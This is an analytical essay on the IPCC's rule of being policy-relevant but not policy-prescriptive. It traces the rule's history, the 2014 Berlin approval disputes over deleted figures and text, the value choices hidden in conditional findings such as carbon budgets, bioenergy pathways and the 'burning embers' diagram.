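# "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive": whether neutrality protects climate and AI risk assessments

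## What the rule says and where it came from

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. It describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". *Policy relevance and neutrality*, a chapter on the history of the formula, opens with this phrase, which dates from 2013. The IPCC informs governments about their choices but does not tell them which to make. Other bodies have copied the rule, including two international assessments of artificial intelligence. The rule's defenders often add that it protects the science, because a panel that recommends nothing gives its opponents less to attack.

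### Relevant, neutral, prescriptive

A text is policy-relevant if it addresses choices that governments face, including the effects that different options would have. It is policy-neutral if it favours no policy or political goal over another. It is policy-prescriptive if it tells decision-makers which policy or goal to adopt.

A report can meet one or two of the requirements of relevance, neutrality and non-prescription without meeting all three. Suppose a coastal state has to decide whether to raise its sea walls. A projection of local sea level in 2100 under high and low emissions meets all three, because it helps with the decision, takes no side and recommends nothing. A paper on a new way to date ancient ice also takes no side and recommends nothing, but it fails on relevance because it is not much help to the state. The statement "The state should raise its walls by a metre" is relevant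 but prescriptive. A report that sets out every cost of the walls but omits the floods they would prevent is not neutral, even if it recommends nothing.

A prescriptive report is never neutral, because recommending a policy means favouring it. But a report that recommends nothing can still be lopsided, because its authors can favour a policy through what they select, compare or leave out. Avoiding prescription is therefore much easier than staying neutral, and it is also easier to check. A reader can search a report for recommendations in an afternoon. Judging whether the report is neutral requires some idea of what a fair selection would have looked like, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

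Even "prescriptive" is imprecise. Jim Skea, whom governments elected as IPCC chair in 2023, calls the panel "the UN advisory body on climate change" in *Science for climate action*. But the sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, writing in *Influence*, the final part of De Pryck and Hulme (2022), take the ban on prescription to mean that the IPCC gives policymakers no advice. Presumably Skea uses "advice" to mean explaining the options, while Lidskog and Sundqvist use it to mean saying which to choose.

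### A panel of governments

The IPCC is "intergovernmental" because its members are states. It had 195 members when Hicks and Ward (2013) described it, and its main decision-making body is a meeting of their representatives. *Origin and Design*, in De Pryck and Hulme (2022), distinguishes this from an "international" panel, which would be a group of scientists from many countries. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but states nominate those scientists, and scientific merit is not necessarily the states' main criterion.

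In an assessment, appointed experts review the existing research on a question, judge how good the evidence is and report the result to decision-makers. They do no new research. In *Policy directed by science*, the Brazilian climate panel (PBMC) goes as far as to claim that the IPCC has no view of its own and only reflects what the scientific community understands, including its disagreements.

Three working groups divide the subject: Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III covers mitigation, mainly ways of cutting emissions. Governments approve the outlines of the reports at the start and the content at the end (Pearce and Mahony, 2023), and they go through the short summaries line by line.

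Neutrality is harder for some of the IPCC's three working groups than for others. A physicist can write about the warming effect of carbon dioxide for a whole career without mentioning a policy, but policies are Working Group III's subject. In the IPCC's early days, this group also prescribed policy, which the rule now forbids.

### When the panel debated policy

The IPCC's founders did not set out to build a neutral body. The fullest early account is *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* by Agrawala (1997), who had worked for Working Group II. It begins in 1985, when scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that the coming century could bring warming greater than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and had just seen an ozone treaty through, wanted a climate treaty next and pressed the United States to act.

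The American government was divided over a climate treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach findings, and the White House thought the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive. They compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, which would use official experts, as the Department of Energy wanted, give the White House time, and keep a treaty possible. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP took up the proposal in 1987. The panel first met in November 1988 and chose the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin as chair.

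Climate scientists readily made policy recommendations in the late 1980s. Two workshops in the autumn of 1987 led to a proposal that policymakers cap the rate of warming at 0.1°C per decade. A conference in Toronto in June 1988 called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Agrawala criticizes the proposed cap. He writes that calling one rate of warming tolerable and a faster one dangerous was a value judgement that scientists had no special qualification to make.

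The WMO asked for an intergovernmental body in June 1987, before either workshop met, so the IPCC's rule does not seem to have begun as a reaction to this activism. The new panel's own instructions were also fairly prescriptive. A General Assembly resolution, which *The Working Group II of the IPCC* (2016), from the Japanese institute GISPRI, dates to December 1988, asked the heads of WMO and UNEP, working through the IPCC, to provide a review and "recommendations", including on the possible elements of a climate convention. This was the UN's first major request to the panel, and it called for the kind of recommendations that the panel later renounced.

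A US State Department official chaired Working Group III, titled "Response Strategies", and lawyers and negotiators dominated it. The IPCC Bureau, the panel's steering committee, considered scientific peer review unrealistic for such a group and did not require it. Members debated policy alternatives and what a treaty might contain. According to *Origin and Design*, the United States used the chair to present its domestic measures as effective and further action as not urgent. In defense of the arrangement, the chapter adds that governments had nowhere else to hold this argument in 1989, and that holding it in Working Group III may have kept it away from the scientists in the other two groups.

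Developing countries had a different complaint. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich industrial states, came to the first plenary session, and 48 came in 1990. A treaty drafted inside the IPCC would have been drafted largely without them. Agrawala names Brazil and Mexico as suspicious of the panel, but notes that many other developing countries, particularly in Africa, supported it. Brazil and Mexico also objected on principle, and better attendance would not have met that objection. They held that climate policy was a question about development, not just a technical matter for experts to settle. They pressed the General Assembly to take charge, and the United States eventually backed them. In 1990 the Assembly created a separate Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee to draft the treaty, while the IPCC continued to assess the science.

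The line between science and policy thus began partly as an agreement about who would negotiate. The IPCC Bureau met in Washington on 15 February 1991, the same month as the negotiating committee's first session. According to its minutes (IPCC 1991), the IPCC was to supply "the most objective analyses" of scientific and technical questions, and of economic questions that were "not part of the negotiations". An economic question was therefore excluded if diplomats were bargaining over it, whether or not it had a factual answer.

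The two bodies remained close after the separation. The committee's executive secretary sat in on the Bureau's next meeting, in August, because of a "special relationship" between them, according to the minutes (IPCC, 1991). The working groups updated their 1990 reports with the treaty talks in mind, and the IPCC (1992) published the updates in time for the Rio summit in June 1992, where governments signed the climate convention. Working Group III did move away from "Response Strategies". Its next report, in 1995, covered the "Economic and Social Dimensions" of climate change, which sounds much less like a subject for negotiation.

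### The written rule

When the IPCC's Bureau met in Nairobi in November 1994, it already described the panel in the terms it has used ever since. Its members wanted the IPCC to remain "an independent scientific-technical body" and to act as a bridge between experts and policymakers (IPCC 1994). They also asked for a review of the "Principles Governing IPCC Work", the two-page document that serves as the panel's constitution, so some version of it already existed.

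The neutrality rule was in the Principles by 1 October 1998, when governments approved a new text in Vienna. Under paragraph 2 of that text, IPCC reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", though they may still have to deal objectively with the science, technology and economics that bear on "the application of particular policies" (IPCC, 1998).

Governments have amended the Principles four times since then, and some of the changes were very small. One proposal before the IPCC (2003) was to replace "Methodological Reports" with "Methodology Reports". But governments have not changed the neutrality sentence, which is word for word the same in the version that the IPCC (2013) adopted after its October 2013 session in Batumi, Georgia.

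The terms "policy-relevant" and "policy-prescriptive" appear nowhere in the Principles. They come from the panel's descriptions of itself, and the panel uses them as if they were equivalent to the Principles' language of neutrality. On 2 February 2010 the IPCC (2010) gave its goal as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information". Two days later, another IPCC (2010) statement quoted the neutrality sentence from the Principles. The two standards differ, as the report on the sea walls showed, and the neutrality standard is harder to meet. It is also worded slightly weakly, since reports "should" be neutral, whereas the panel "shall" do its best to reach consensus.

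The second half of the sentence still allows authors to write about policies, as long as they do so objectively. They may, for example, describe what a carbon tax would cost and how it would affect emissions. The Principles give no test for telling an objective treatment of a carbon tax from an argument for one.

### Two reasons for the rule

One justification for the rule is democratic. Choosing a climate goal means weighing, for example, islanders' homes against the price of fuel. Scientific expertise doesn't give anyone the authority to make that choice for other people. Elected governments have that authority, or at least a better claim to it. Ottmar Edenhofer, then a co-chair of Working Group III, and his colleague Jan Minx described a division of labour in which scientists are mapmakers who chart the paths to alternative climate goals, and policymakers are navigators who decide on the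 route. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research summarised their view in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*.

The argument is good but has one weakness: many of the IPCC's member governments did not win a free election, and the rule leaves policy choices to them just as it does to the others. Those choices are democratic only where the government answers to voters.

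The other justification is that the rule protects the panel's scientific credibility. Agrawala reports that the IPCC's managers defended avoiding policy recommendations as the only way to do this, while critics thought that this "sanitized approach" had made the panel less useful than it could have been. Bolin also kept the IPCC from directly shaping research priorities, because he believed that experts with a say over future funding would draw politics into the assessment. Lidskog and Sundqvist call non-prescription the cornerstone of the IPCC's work and say its purpose is to keep the results from becoming politicised, but they no longer think this is enough. Governments set themselves a temperature goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and Lidskog and Sundqvist want the panel to advise on how to reach it.

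People tend to offer the two justifications together, but they are different kinds of claim. The democratic justification concerns who is entitled to decide, so it would stand however much opponents attacked the IPCC. The protective justification is a prediction that a body that keeps to the rule will suffer fewer partisan attacks, or less harmful ones, than it would if it made recommendations. That prediction could be wrong. Opponents may dislike the findings themselves, or the policies they expect to follow from them, and in either case leaving out recommendations would not placate them.

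An early episode suggests that neutrality may not protect the IPCC from attack. In the run-up to the Rio summit, Agrawala writes, two lobbying arms of the American fossil-fuel industry, the Global Climate Coalition and the Climate Council, turned their attention to the panel and brought with them the Washington habit of discrediting the messenger. At the time, the panel was handing treaty-making over to the negotiators. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what the same lobbyists would have done to a panel that openly demanded a carbon tax. But it is reason enough to test the protective claim against evidence, even though the democratic claim can't be tested this way and doesn't need to be.

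## How the IPCC enforces the rule in drafting and approval

Governments and authors settle between themselves whether a sentence in an IPCC report is prescriptive, with no referee to rule on it. They do this over the years it takes to produce a report, mostly before the public sees anything.

### Before the plenary

Governments first decide whether to produce a report and when it is due, and they approve an outline that gives the chapter titles and the topics under each. Kari De Pryck, who observed the panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes this stage in a chapter on government approval in *Part IV* of De Pryck and Hulme (2022). Delegates go over the outline's vocabulary and consider how different audiences might read it. Some have opposed the term "fossil fuel" because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main cause of warming. Governments make the final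 decision on the outline, but it leaves authors considerable freedom in how they treat each topic.

Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and each working group's bureau, whose members the governments have elected, chooses among the nominees. This choice can affect the text even though none of it has been written yet. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue that ties of shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report. Their evidence comes from governments' comments on Working Group III's latest summary.

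Experts review the drafts first, then experts and governments review them together, then governments alone. Working Group III received more than 38,000 comments on its 2014 report. At this stage, authors have to answer every comment but do not have to accept it. Some reviewers complain that a draft is prescriptive, as a US government reviewer did about the "burning embers", a diagram of climate risks at different temperatures. Many other complaints are about balance. The IPCC's *Comments on the Final Draft Summary for Policymakers* for the 2014 report runs to 310 pages. One comment is that the draft overstates the role of private companies and neglects the duty of rich countries to provide public money. Another is that it gives renewable energy too little weight.

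Authors also learn from the comments which passages governments will contest later. De Pryck writes that this can lead authors to censor themselves, although they sometimes keep a passage and defend it. The minutes don't record self-censorship, so a count of what governments delete in the plenary probably understates their influence.

### Two vetoes

The plenary usually lasts a week. Governments often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, according to *Politics of approval*, a study of how governments shape the text. The authors sit on a podium while delegates go through the draft line by line. When a delegate objects, the authors explain the sentence or offer new wording. If that fails, the chair sends the delegates who disagree to the back of the room for a "huddle", or to a "contact group" in a separate room, co-chaired by one delegate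 from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak.

Any single government can block a sentence by dissenting. The authors' power is less formal, but the panel would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent, and they can threaten to resign. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalled that governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice when the authors talked of resigning, which "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative".

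When neither side gives way, the procedures allow a footnote recording the disagreement. But governments dislike being named in a summary and generally ask for their reservations to go into the minutes of the session. They may also agree to delete the passage. In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, then a co-chair of Working Group II, compared the process to a pair of valves, with scientists able to move findings into or out of the summary and governments able only to move them out.

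This is about as strong a safeguard against prescription as anyone could design, since a recommendation would need the consent of the authors and every government in the room. But it does not prevent lopsided omissions, such as leaving the floods out of the sea-wall report, and it makes omissions more likely because both the authors and the governments can veto text.

### Berlin, April 2014

Governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III's 2014 report while they were negotiating the treaty they adopted in Paris the next year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) follows the session almost sentence by sentence. The neutrality rule came up early, when Saudi Arabia, supported by China, wanted the introduction to state that the report recommended no particular goal. Switzerland thought this unnecessary because IPCC reports are not meant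 to be prescriptive. Delegates agreed on text saying that the report assesses options and recommends none of them.

The worst dispute was over figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. Emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off over the previous decade, while those of upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. Pidcock (2014) explains in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* that emerging economies feared this would count against them in the treaty talks, and that industrialised countries were just as unhappy to read about their historical responsibility.

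A contact group argued about the figures for three days. The authors said that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that researchers used it widely. Opponents said that a country's income at one date gave biased results and did not "capture history", and that negotiators would carry the categories into the treaty talks. Some spoke of science "manipulated for political purposes". They proposed other groupings, such as developed and developing countries, but the authors replied that these would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low. On the last day the authors offered to drop the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on method, but this also failed.

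Governments then deleted three figures that used the income groups, a fourth that used regions, and the accompanying text. They also removed two references to the chapters that still contained the material. Germany proposed mentioning that ten countries produced about 70 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, but the proposal failed.

Saudi Arabia objected that comparisons between fixed groups of countries can mislead when some countries are moving from one group to another, in a statement reproduced by Raman (2014) in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*. The objection to the method was reasonable, since any grouping brings out some differences and hides others, but it is an argument for printing a second grouping next to the first. Governments also deleted the regional figure, which left the summary with no chart of how much different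 kinds of country emit.

### "Prescriptive" as an objection

The Bulletin does not record anyone calling the income figures prescriptive, but delegates did use the word that week, sometimes to object to plain statements of fact.

According to the draft, scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C involve cutting global emissions by 40 to 70 percent between 2010 and 2050. Several developing countries called the numbers prescriptive and wanted them removed. The sentence describes what a set of model runs have in common, without recommending that governments try to stay below 2°C. The numbers stayed in, with more detail about scenarios that allow higher concentrations of greenhouse gases. The Maldives and Saudi Arabia made the same objection to an estimate that "total climate finance" came to between $343 billion and $385 billion a year. Countries disagree about what counts as climate finance,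 so the objection to the label was fair. The authors replaced the label with a description of what the estimate covered and kept the figures.

In other cases the objection was sound. An earlier draft mentioned a need to open up markets, which is very close to a policy recommendation, and the approved text leaves it out. Spain wanted the summary to mention a level playing field for renewable energy, but the authors refused, saying this would be prescriptive. The United States complained that a paragraph on how costs fall on different countries mixed science with policy-prescriptive material, and the authors rewrote it. Austria used the formula to defend the text. After Saudi Arabia tried to change a sentence on how much of the growth in emissions came from fossil fuels, Austria asked delegates to accept findings that were politically relevant and not prescriptive.

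The word did serve as an objection to true but unwelcome facts, but not a very effective one, since both contested numbers stayed in. The governments that removed the income figures did so by withholding consent, and never had to show that the figures broke the neutrality rule.

### Two hours for international cooperation

Governments reached the section on international cooperation at about ten o'clock on the last Friday night. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who had led the drafting with Zou Ji, described what followed in an open letter to the working group's co-chairs (*Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins 2014). He wrote that a contact group had two hours to agree on wording, and did so by deleting almost 75 percent of the text. In some cases, one or two countries could get a sentence removed.

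The passage on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, shows the effect of the deletions. A reader who signed as RWL compared the draft and the approved text on a mailing list. The draft described the protocol as the first binding step under the climate convention but said it "has had limited effects on global emissions" because some countries never ratified it, some missed their targets, and the targets covered only part of the world economy. The approved summary says that the protocol "offers lessons" about participation, implementation, flexibility mechanisms and environmental effectiveness, but does not say what they are.

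The draft passage evaluated a policy that governments had already tried, without recommending anything. The IPCC's Principles allow authors to deal objectively with the application of particular policies. Doubt about the evidence can't explain the change, because the approved sentence keeps the authors' label of "medium evidence, low agreement".

Stavins instead attributed the deletions to an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". Several of the delegates in the contact group, perhaps most, also negotiated for their countries in the UN climate talks, so the IPCC was asking them to approve a review of their own work. He did not blame any bloc, because delegates from rich and poor countries had behaved in much the same way. If he is right, the deletions favoured governments in general rather than one side of the climate debate, because they removed an assessment of how well the governments'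 treaties had worked.

### Accurate, but selective

The co-chairs answered Stavins in a letter, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They conceded that governments had been unlikely to approve all of the findings, but stressed that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the longer documents were unaffected. In *Science* that July, the political scientist David Victor and his colleagues objected that a few countries could block findings on which many scientists had agreed after years of review. They did not think the IPCC could avoid this by keeping to less political subjects, because its conclusions were impossible to separate from policy. Ottmar Edenhofer, the co-chair who had called scientists mapmakers, denied that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. He told PIK that he would have liked a more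 far-reaching consensus but considered the summary scientifically credible.

Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also helped write the report, defended government approval on different grounds in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). They pointed out that governments only "accept" the long report but "approve" the summary, which gives them a sense of ownership. They argued that the summary would probably become less relevant to policy if the IPCC shut governments out.

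The two camps disagreed less than they seemed to. In *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up post in Resources, Stavins wrote that governments had deleted text from his section but never added any. Some of the approved sentences are new, but they contain less information than the ones they replaced. He also accepted that government approval has benefits, because through it every member government has formally agreed that climate change is real, caused by people and dangerous.

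Edenhofer and his co-chairs have a good case that the summary was accurate, but they did not show that its content was selected fairly, which neutrality also requires. An author who accepts a cut at one in the morning because the alternative is no text at all does not necessarily consider the remaining text balanced.

Ownership has also proved weaker than its defenders hoped. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated for the record that this did not mean it endorsed all of the findings. At the UN climate conference that followed, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report.

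### Who speaks for the panel

Line-by-line approval applies only to documents, so it can't stop an IPCC chair from going on television to demand a carbon tax. Rules on public statements came later, after errors in the 2007 assessment led the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair to ask the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review. In August 2010 the council recommended, among other things, stricter rules on conflicts of interest and a communications strategy with guidance on who could speak for the IPCC and how.

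Governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011, a disclosure form that November and a communications strategy in June 2012. Under the strategy, people who speak for the IPCC should stick to the content of its approved reports and avoid anything that could be seen as advocacy. Scientists may still give their own opinions, as long as they do not present them as the panel's.

Governments argued over the conflict-of-interest rules in Berlin on the same day they approved the shortened section on cooperation. Expert advisers had concluded that IPCC Bureau members have an inherent conflict of interest because governments nominate them, and that members should preferably disclose any role in other climate bodies, such as the treaty talks. Brazil disagreed and wanted lead authors and officials to work more closely together to make the science more relevant to policy. Saudi Arabia and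 the Maldives worried about the effect on developing countries' participation. The chair promised to pass the comments on. The advice concerned the panel's own officers, so it did not address Stavins's complaint about delegates who negotiate the treaties they are asked to help assess.

### Where authors draw the line

IPCC authors do most of the enforcement themselves, through their own judgment, long before a delegate sees the text. *Science for transformative change* (2024), a study from Örebro University in Sweden, draws on interviews with 18 IPCC experts in 2020. All of them accepted the distinction between relevance and prescription and thought that the panel had largely avoided prescription. They described three ways of doing so.

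One way to follow the rule is to write about options and their consequences without saying who is responsible. Another is to start from goals that governments have already adopted, such as those of the Paris Agreement, so that the report only supports existing policy. The experts also mentioned presenting climate change in terms that fit existing political understandings of it.

These are good ways to avoid an objection in the plenary, but they do not make a text neutral. An author who never says who emits the gases has already left out the kind of information that was deleted in Berlin. Fitting a report to existing political understandings favors policies that already fit them. The study suggests that silence about emitters has more to do with strategy than with relevance.

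One interviewee said that authors hear "over and over" that they must not prescribe, but the panel's leaders then talk about the urgency of action in a way that sounds "a little bit or a lot like advocacy". An expert who had been involved almost from the beginning said that scientists now make judgements that would have terrified them twenty years ago. The study concludes that the line between policy relevance and prescription has moved gradually, without anyone discussing or deciding on the change.

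The sample is small. The researchers contacted about 60 people and 18 agreed to take part, only three of them from the global South. The participants were also judging their own work, so their belief that the IPCC has followed the rule is weak evidence that it has. Their account of how they try to follow it is more useful.

### From wording to timing

Later approvals have followed the Berlin pattern, with some new tactics. When governments met online in 2021 to approve Working Group I's summary, Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked whether the wording followed the IPCC's official scale of confidence and likelihood. It objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline statement on human influence. The authors kept the word, and the compromise changed only what it applied to, from the climate system to the atmosphere, ocean and land. Jessica O'Reilly, who describes the episode in De Pryck and Hulme,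 sees such interventions partly as a way to slow the proceedings. Bayer and Crippa (2025) study such behaviour more systematically in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, using governments' written comments on draft summaries, and attribute attempts to shape the text to national interest.

In the seventh assessment, the main dispute has been about dates. Many governments want the working groups to finish by 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", the review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, have resisted that schedule, arguing that it would leave developing countries too little time to contribute. Governments approved the outlines of the three main reports in Hangzhou in February 2025 but did not agree on a timetable there or in Lima that October. A late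 report would be of little use to the governments conducting the stocktake, even if it were perfectly neutral.

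## Conditional findings and the value choices they leave in

IPCC authors can write about emissions cuts without prescribing them if they state the goal as a condition. "Governments should cut emissions" is prescriptive. "If warming is to stay below 1.5°C, emissions must fall by this much" is a conditional finding, which leaves the choice of goal to the reader. Authors still make other choices that depend on values, and readers can easily miss these in the finished sentence.

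### From a goal to a means

The case for cutting emissions combines a goal, such as keeping warming below 1.5°C, with a causal claim that warming will stay below 1.5°C only if people emit no more than a certain amount of carbon dioxide from now on. A neutral assessment supplies only the causal claim. Anyone who accepts both the claim and the goal has a reason to keep emissions within that limit.

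Working Group I's 2021 summary contains a clear example of a conditional finding: "limiting human-induced global warming to a specific level requires limiting cumulative CO2 emissions". The IPCC began the sentence with "From a physical science perspective", presumably so that readers would not take "requires" as an order.

Readers can also use a conditional finding to reconsider the goal it assumes. A government that learns what limiting warming to 1.5°C requires may cut its emissions, or it may decide that the target is too expensive and settle for 2°C. An island state and an oil exporter can therefore accept the same finding and draw opposite conclusions from it, which is a good reason to call the finding neutral.

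The closer a report gets to actual policy, the less of it can take the strict conditional form. Stopping warming at any level, whether 1.5°C or 4°C, requires reaching net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. But no government strictly needs a carbon tax to get there, because it could use regulations or subsidies instead. "If warming is to stay below 1.5°C, governments must tax carbon" is therefore false. Authors can only write that a tax is one way to reach net zero, and then they have to decide which other ways to describe and at what length.

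Someone also has to choose the goal in the "if" clause. "If households are to pay no more for energy than they do now, emissions can fall by only this much" would also be a conditional finding that recommends nothing, but a summary full of such sentences would read like an argument for cutting emissions slowly. IPCC authors can answer that they start from the Paris goals of 1.5°C and 2°C, but governments have also adopted goals for poverty and economic growth that authors could start from instead.

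### How much carbon dioxide is left

The carbon budget is probably the best-known conditional finding about the climate. It is the total carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping a given chance of limiting warming to a given level.

The idea works because warming rises almost in a straight line with the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes adds 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. If scientists knew the slope of the line exactly, they could give a single budget for each temperature. Since they do not, the IPCC gave five budgets for each temperature in 2021, all counted from the start of 2020:

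| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C (billion tonnes) | Years it lasts at 40 billion tonnes a year | Net zero year if emissions fall in a straight line | Budget for 2°C (billion tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | 900 | 22.5 | 2065 | 2,300 |
| 33% | 650 | 16.25 | 2052 | 1,700 |
| 50% | 500 | 12.5 | 2045 | 1,350 |
| 67% | 400 | 10 | 2040 | 1,150 |
| 83% | 300 | 7.5 | 2035 | 900 |

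The years follow from the budgets by arithmetic. At a steady 40 billion tonnes a year, close to what the world emits now, a budget of 500 billion tonnes lasts 12.5 years. If emissions instead fall in a straight line to zero, they average half as much and the budget lasts twice as long.

How high a chance of staying below 1.5°C to aim for is a value judgment that science cannot settle. For an 83 percent chance, the world has to reach net zero ten years earlier than for an even chance. People who stand to lose their island will probably want the higher chance, while coal miners who stand to lose their jobs may settle for the lower one. The Paris Agreement names temperatures but no probabilities. Anyone who writes that "the budget for 1.5°C is 500 billion tonnes" has therefore chosen an even chance, which governments never agreed on.

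The table lists 900 billion tonnes twice, so a government that plans for that total can announce either an 83 percent chance of staying below 2°C or a 17 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. Both statements are true, but the plan sounds prudent in the first and like giving up in the second.

These budgets also contain another, much less visible condition. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) updates the calculation to the start of 2026. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24°C over 2016 to 2025, which leaves 0.26°C before 1.5°C. Pollutants other than carbon dioxide will use up about 0.10°C of that, leaving 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, this allows roughly 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that period. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of this by the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks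 account for another 7 billion, which leaves about 140 billion. The published figure for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C is 130 billion tonnes, presumably because the inputs given here are rounded.

The 0.10°C depends on what happens to the other pollutants. The calculation assumes that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about 80 percent. If farmers and gas companies do not cut their methane, the budget for carbon dioxide is smaller. In the 2021 table, larger or smaller cuts in these other emissions could raise or lower any budget by 220 billion tonnes or more, which is more than the difference between the budgets for a 50 percent and an 83 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. The full conditional should therefore read "If warming is to stay below 1.5°C, with this probability, and if the world also halves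 its methane emissions, then...", though hardly anyone quotes it that way.

The probabilities also cover less uncertainty than they appear to. In Forster's update, they include uncertainty about how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide in the short run but not, for example, about whether warming continues after emissions stop. With the wider uncertainties included, some of the budgets for low temperature limits and high probabilities fall below zero. Leaving out an uncertainty may be reasonable if nobody can estimate it well, but it changes what "67 percent" means for a government relying on it.

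The remaining carbon budget fell from 500 billion tonnes in 2020 to 130 billion in 2026, mostly because people emitted about 250 billion tonnes in between. Scientists also revised their estimate of how much warming will appear as the air gets cleaner and loses particles that reflect sunlight, which took away roughly another 100 billion.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives the latest published budget, dated 10 November 2026. It reports that 150 billion tonnes remain before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is three and a half years of emissions at this year's rate of about 43.3 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) includes the same figure in its list of main results. Neither attaches a probability to it. The scientists involved would presumably explain the probability if asked, but the public sees the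 finding without the choice of probability behind it.

Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) reported that a temporary breach of 1.5°C was now "inevitable". Authors can change the condition from "if warming is to stay below 1.5°C" to "if warming is to return below 1.5°C by 2100", but these are different goals. The IPCC found that even if people removed enough carbon dioxide to bring temperatures back down, sea level rise would take centuries to millennia to reverse. Somebody has to decide whether a world that exceeds 1.5°C and later returns below it has met the Paris goal, because climate models cannot settle that question.

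### Bioenergy in the modelled pathways

A world that has exceeded its carbon budget can get back within it only by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Many of the pathways in Working Group III's 2014 report did this using bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Farmers would grow plants, which absorb carbon dioxide. Power stations would burn the plants for energy, and operators would capture the carbon dioxide at the chimney and bury it. The models assumed heavy use of this technology, although it was largely speculative at the time.

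The technology looks attractive in these models partly because they discount future costs. The models generally select the cheapest route to a target, and a dollar spent later counts for less than a dollar spent now. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $50 to avoid emitting a tonne today and $200 to remove a tonne in fifty years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the $200 counts as about $17 today, so it is cheaper to emit now and remove later. At 1 percent, it counts as about $122, so it is cheaper to cut emissions now.

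Economists have argued for decades about the right discount rate, and the dispute is partly about ethics, because a high rate gives little weight to the people who will have to pay for the removal. The pathways are therefore conditional findings: if warming is to stay below 2°C at the lowest total cost, at this discount rate, and if this technology works at scale, then the world will use this much of it. A reader who forgets the conditions about cost, discount rate and technology is left with "2°C requires bioenergy with carbon capture". That statement is too strong, since earlier and steeper emissions cuts would also keep to the carbon budget.

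In 2015 Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson, among others, accused the modellers of telling policymakers what they wanted to hear, which was that their targets were still within reach even though they had done little to meet them. The modellers could reply that their job was to show as many routes as possible, including ones that depend on new technology. This is fair as long as the report shows the other routes equally well. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen think it did not. In their view, the panel had become a "corridor-maker" that confined the debate to routes that look efficient in economic models. Routes with less economic growth, for example, hardly featured.

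Since 2015, bioenergy with carbon capture has entered national plans and scenarios, including some scenarios that National Grid published in Britain in 2021. Beck and others suspect that the IPCC's pathways contributed to this. The timing is only weak evidence for that, because a technology that lets governments put off difficult cuts would have appealed to them anyway. So far, the technology is much more common in scenarios than in actual use. The Global Carbon Project estimates that all novel methods of removing carbon dioxide, which exclude planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, or about two million tonnes.

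The IPCC has tried to deal with this problem through a disclaimer. In a footnote to its 2021 summary, it says it is "neutral with regard to the assumptions" behind the social and economic storylines of its scenarios, and that the storylines do not cover every possibility. This is honest, but a panel can be neutral about each scenario and still choose an unbalanced set.

### The colour of danger

Findings about damage also require someone to judge how bad the damage is. The 1992 climate convention commits governments to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define the word. In its 2001 report, Working Group II tried to help with a diagram that its authors nicknamed the "burning embers". It has five columns, one for each "reason for concern", such as threats to unique ecosystems or total economic damage. Each column changes from white through yellow to red as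 temperatures rise. The group wanted readers to look at the colours and decide for themselves what was dangerous.

The geographer Martin Mahony studied the diagram's history in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (2015), interviewing 13 of the scientists who had worked on it. An economist on the team told him that they had no formula for placing the colours: "We were looking at the evidence and then using value judgements". The scientists deliberately blurred the boundaries between colours because they could not claim that 1.9 degrees was good and 2.1 degrees was bad.

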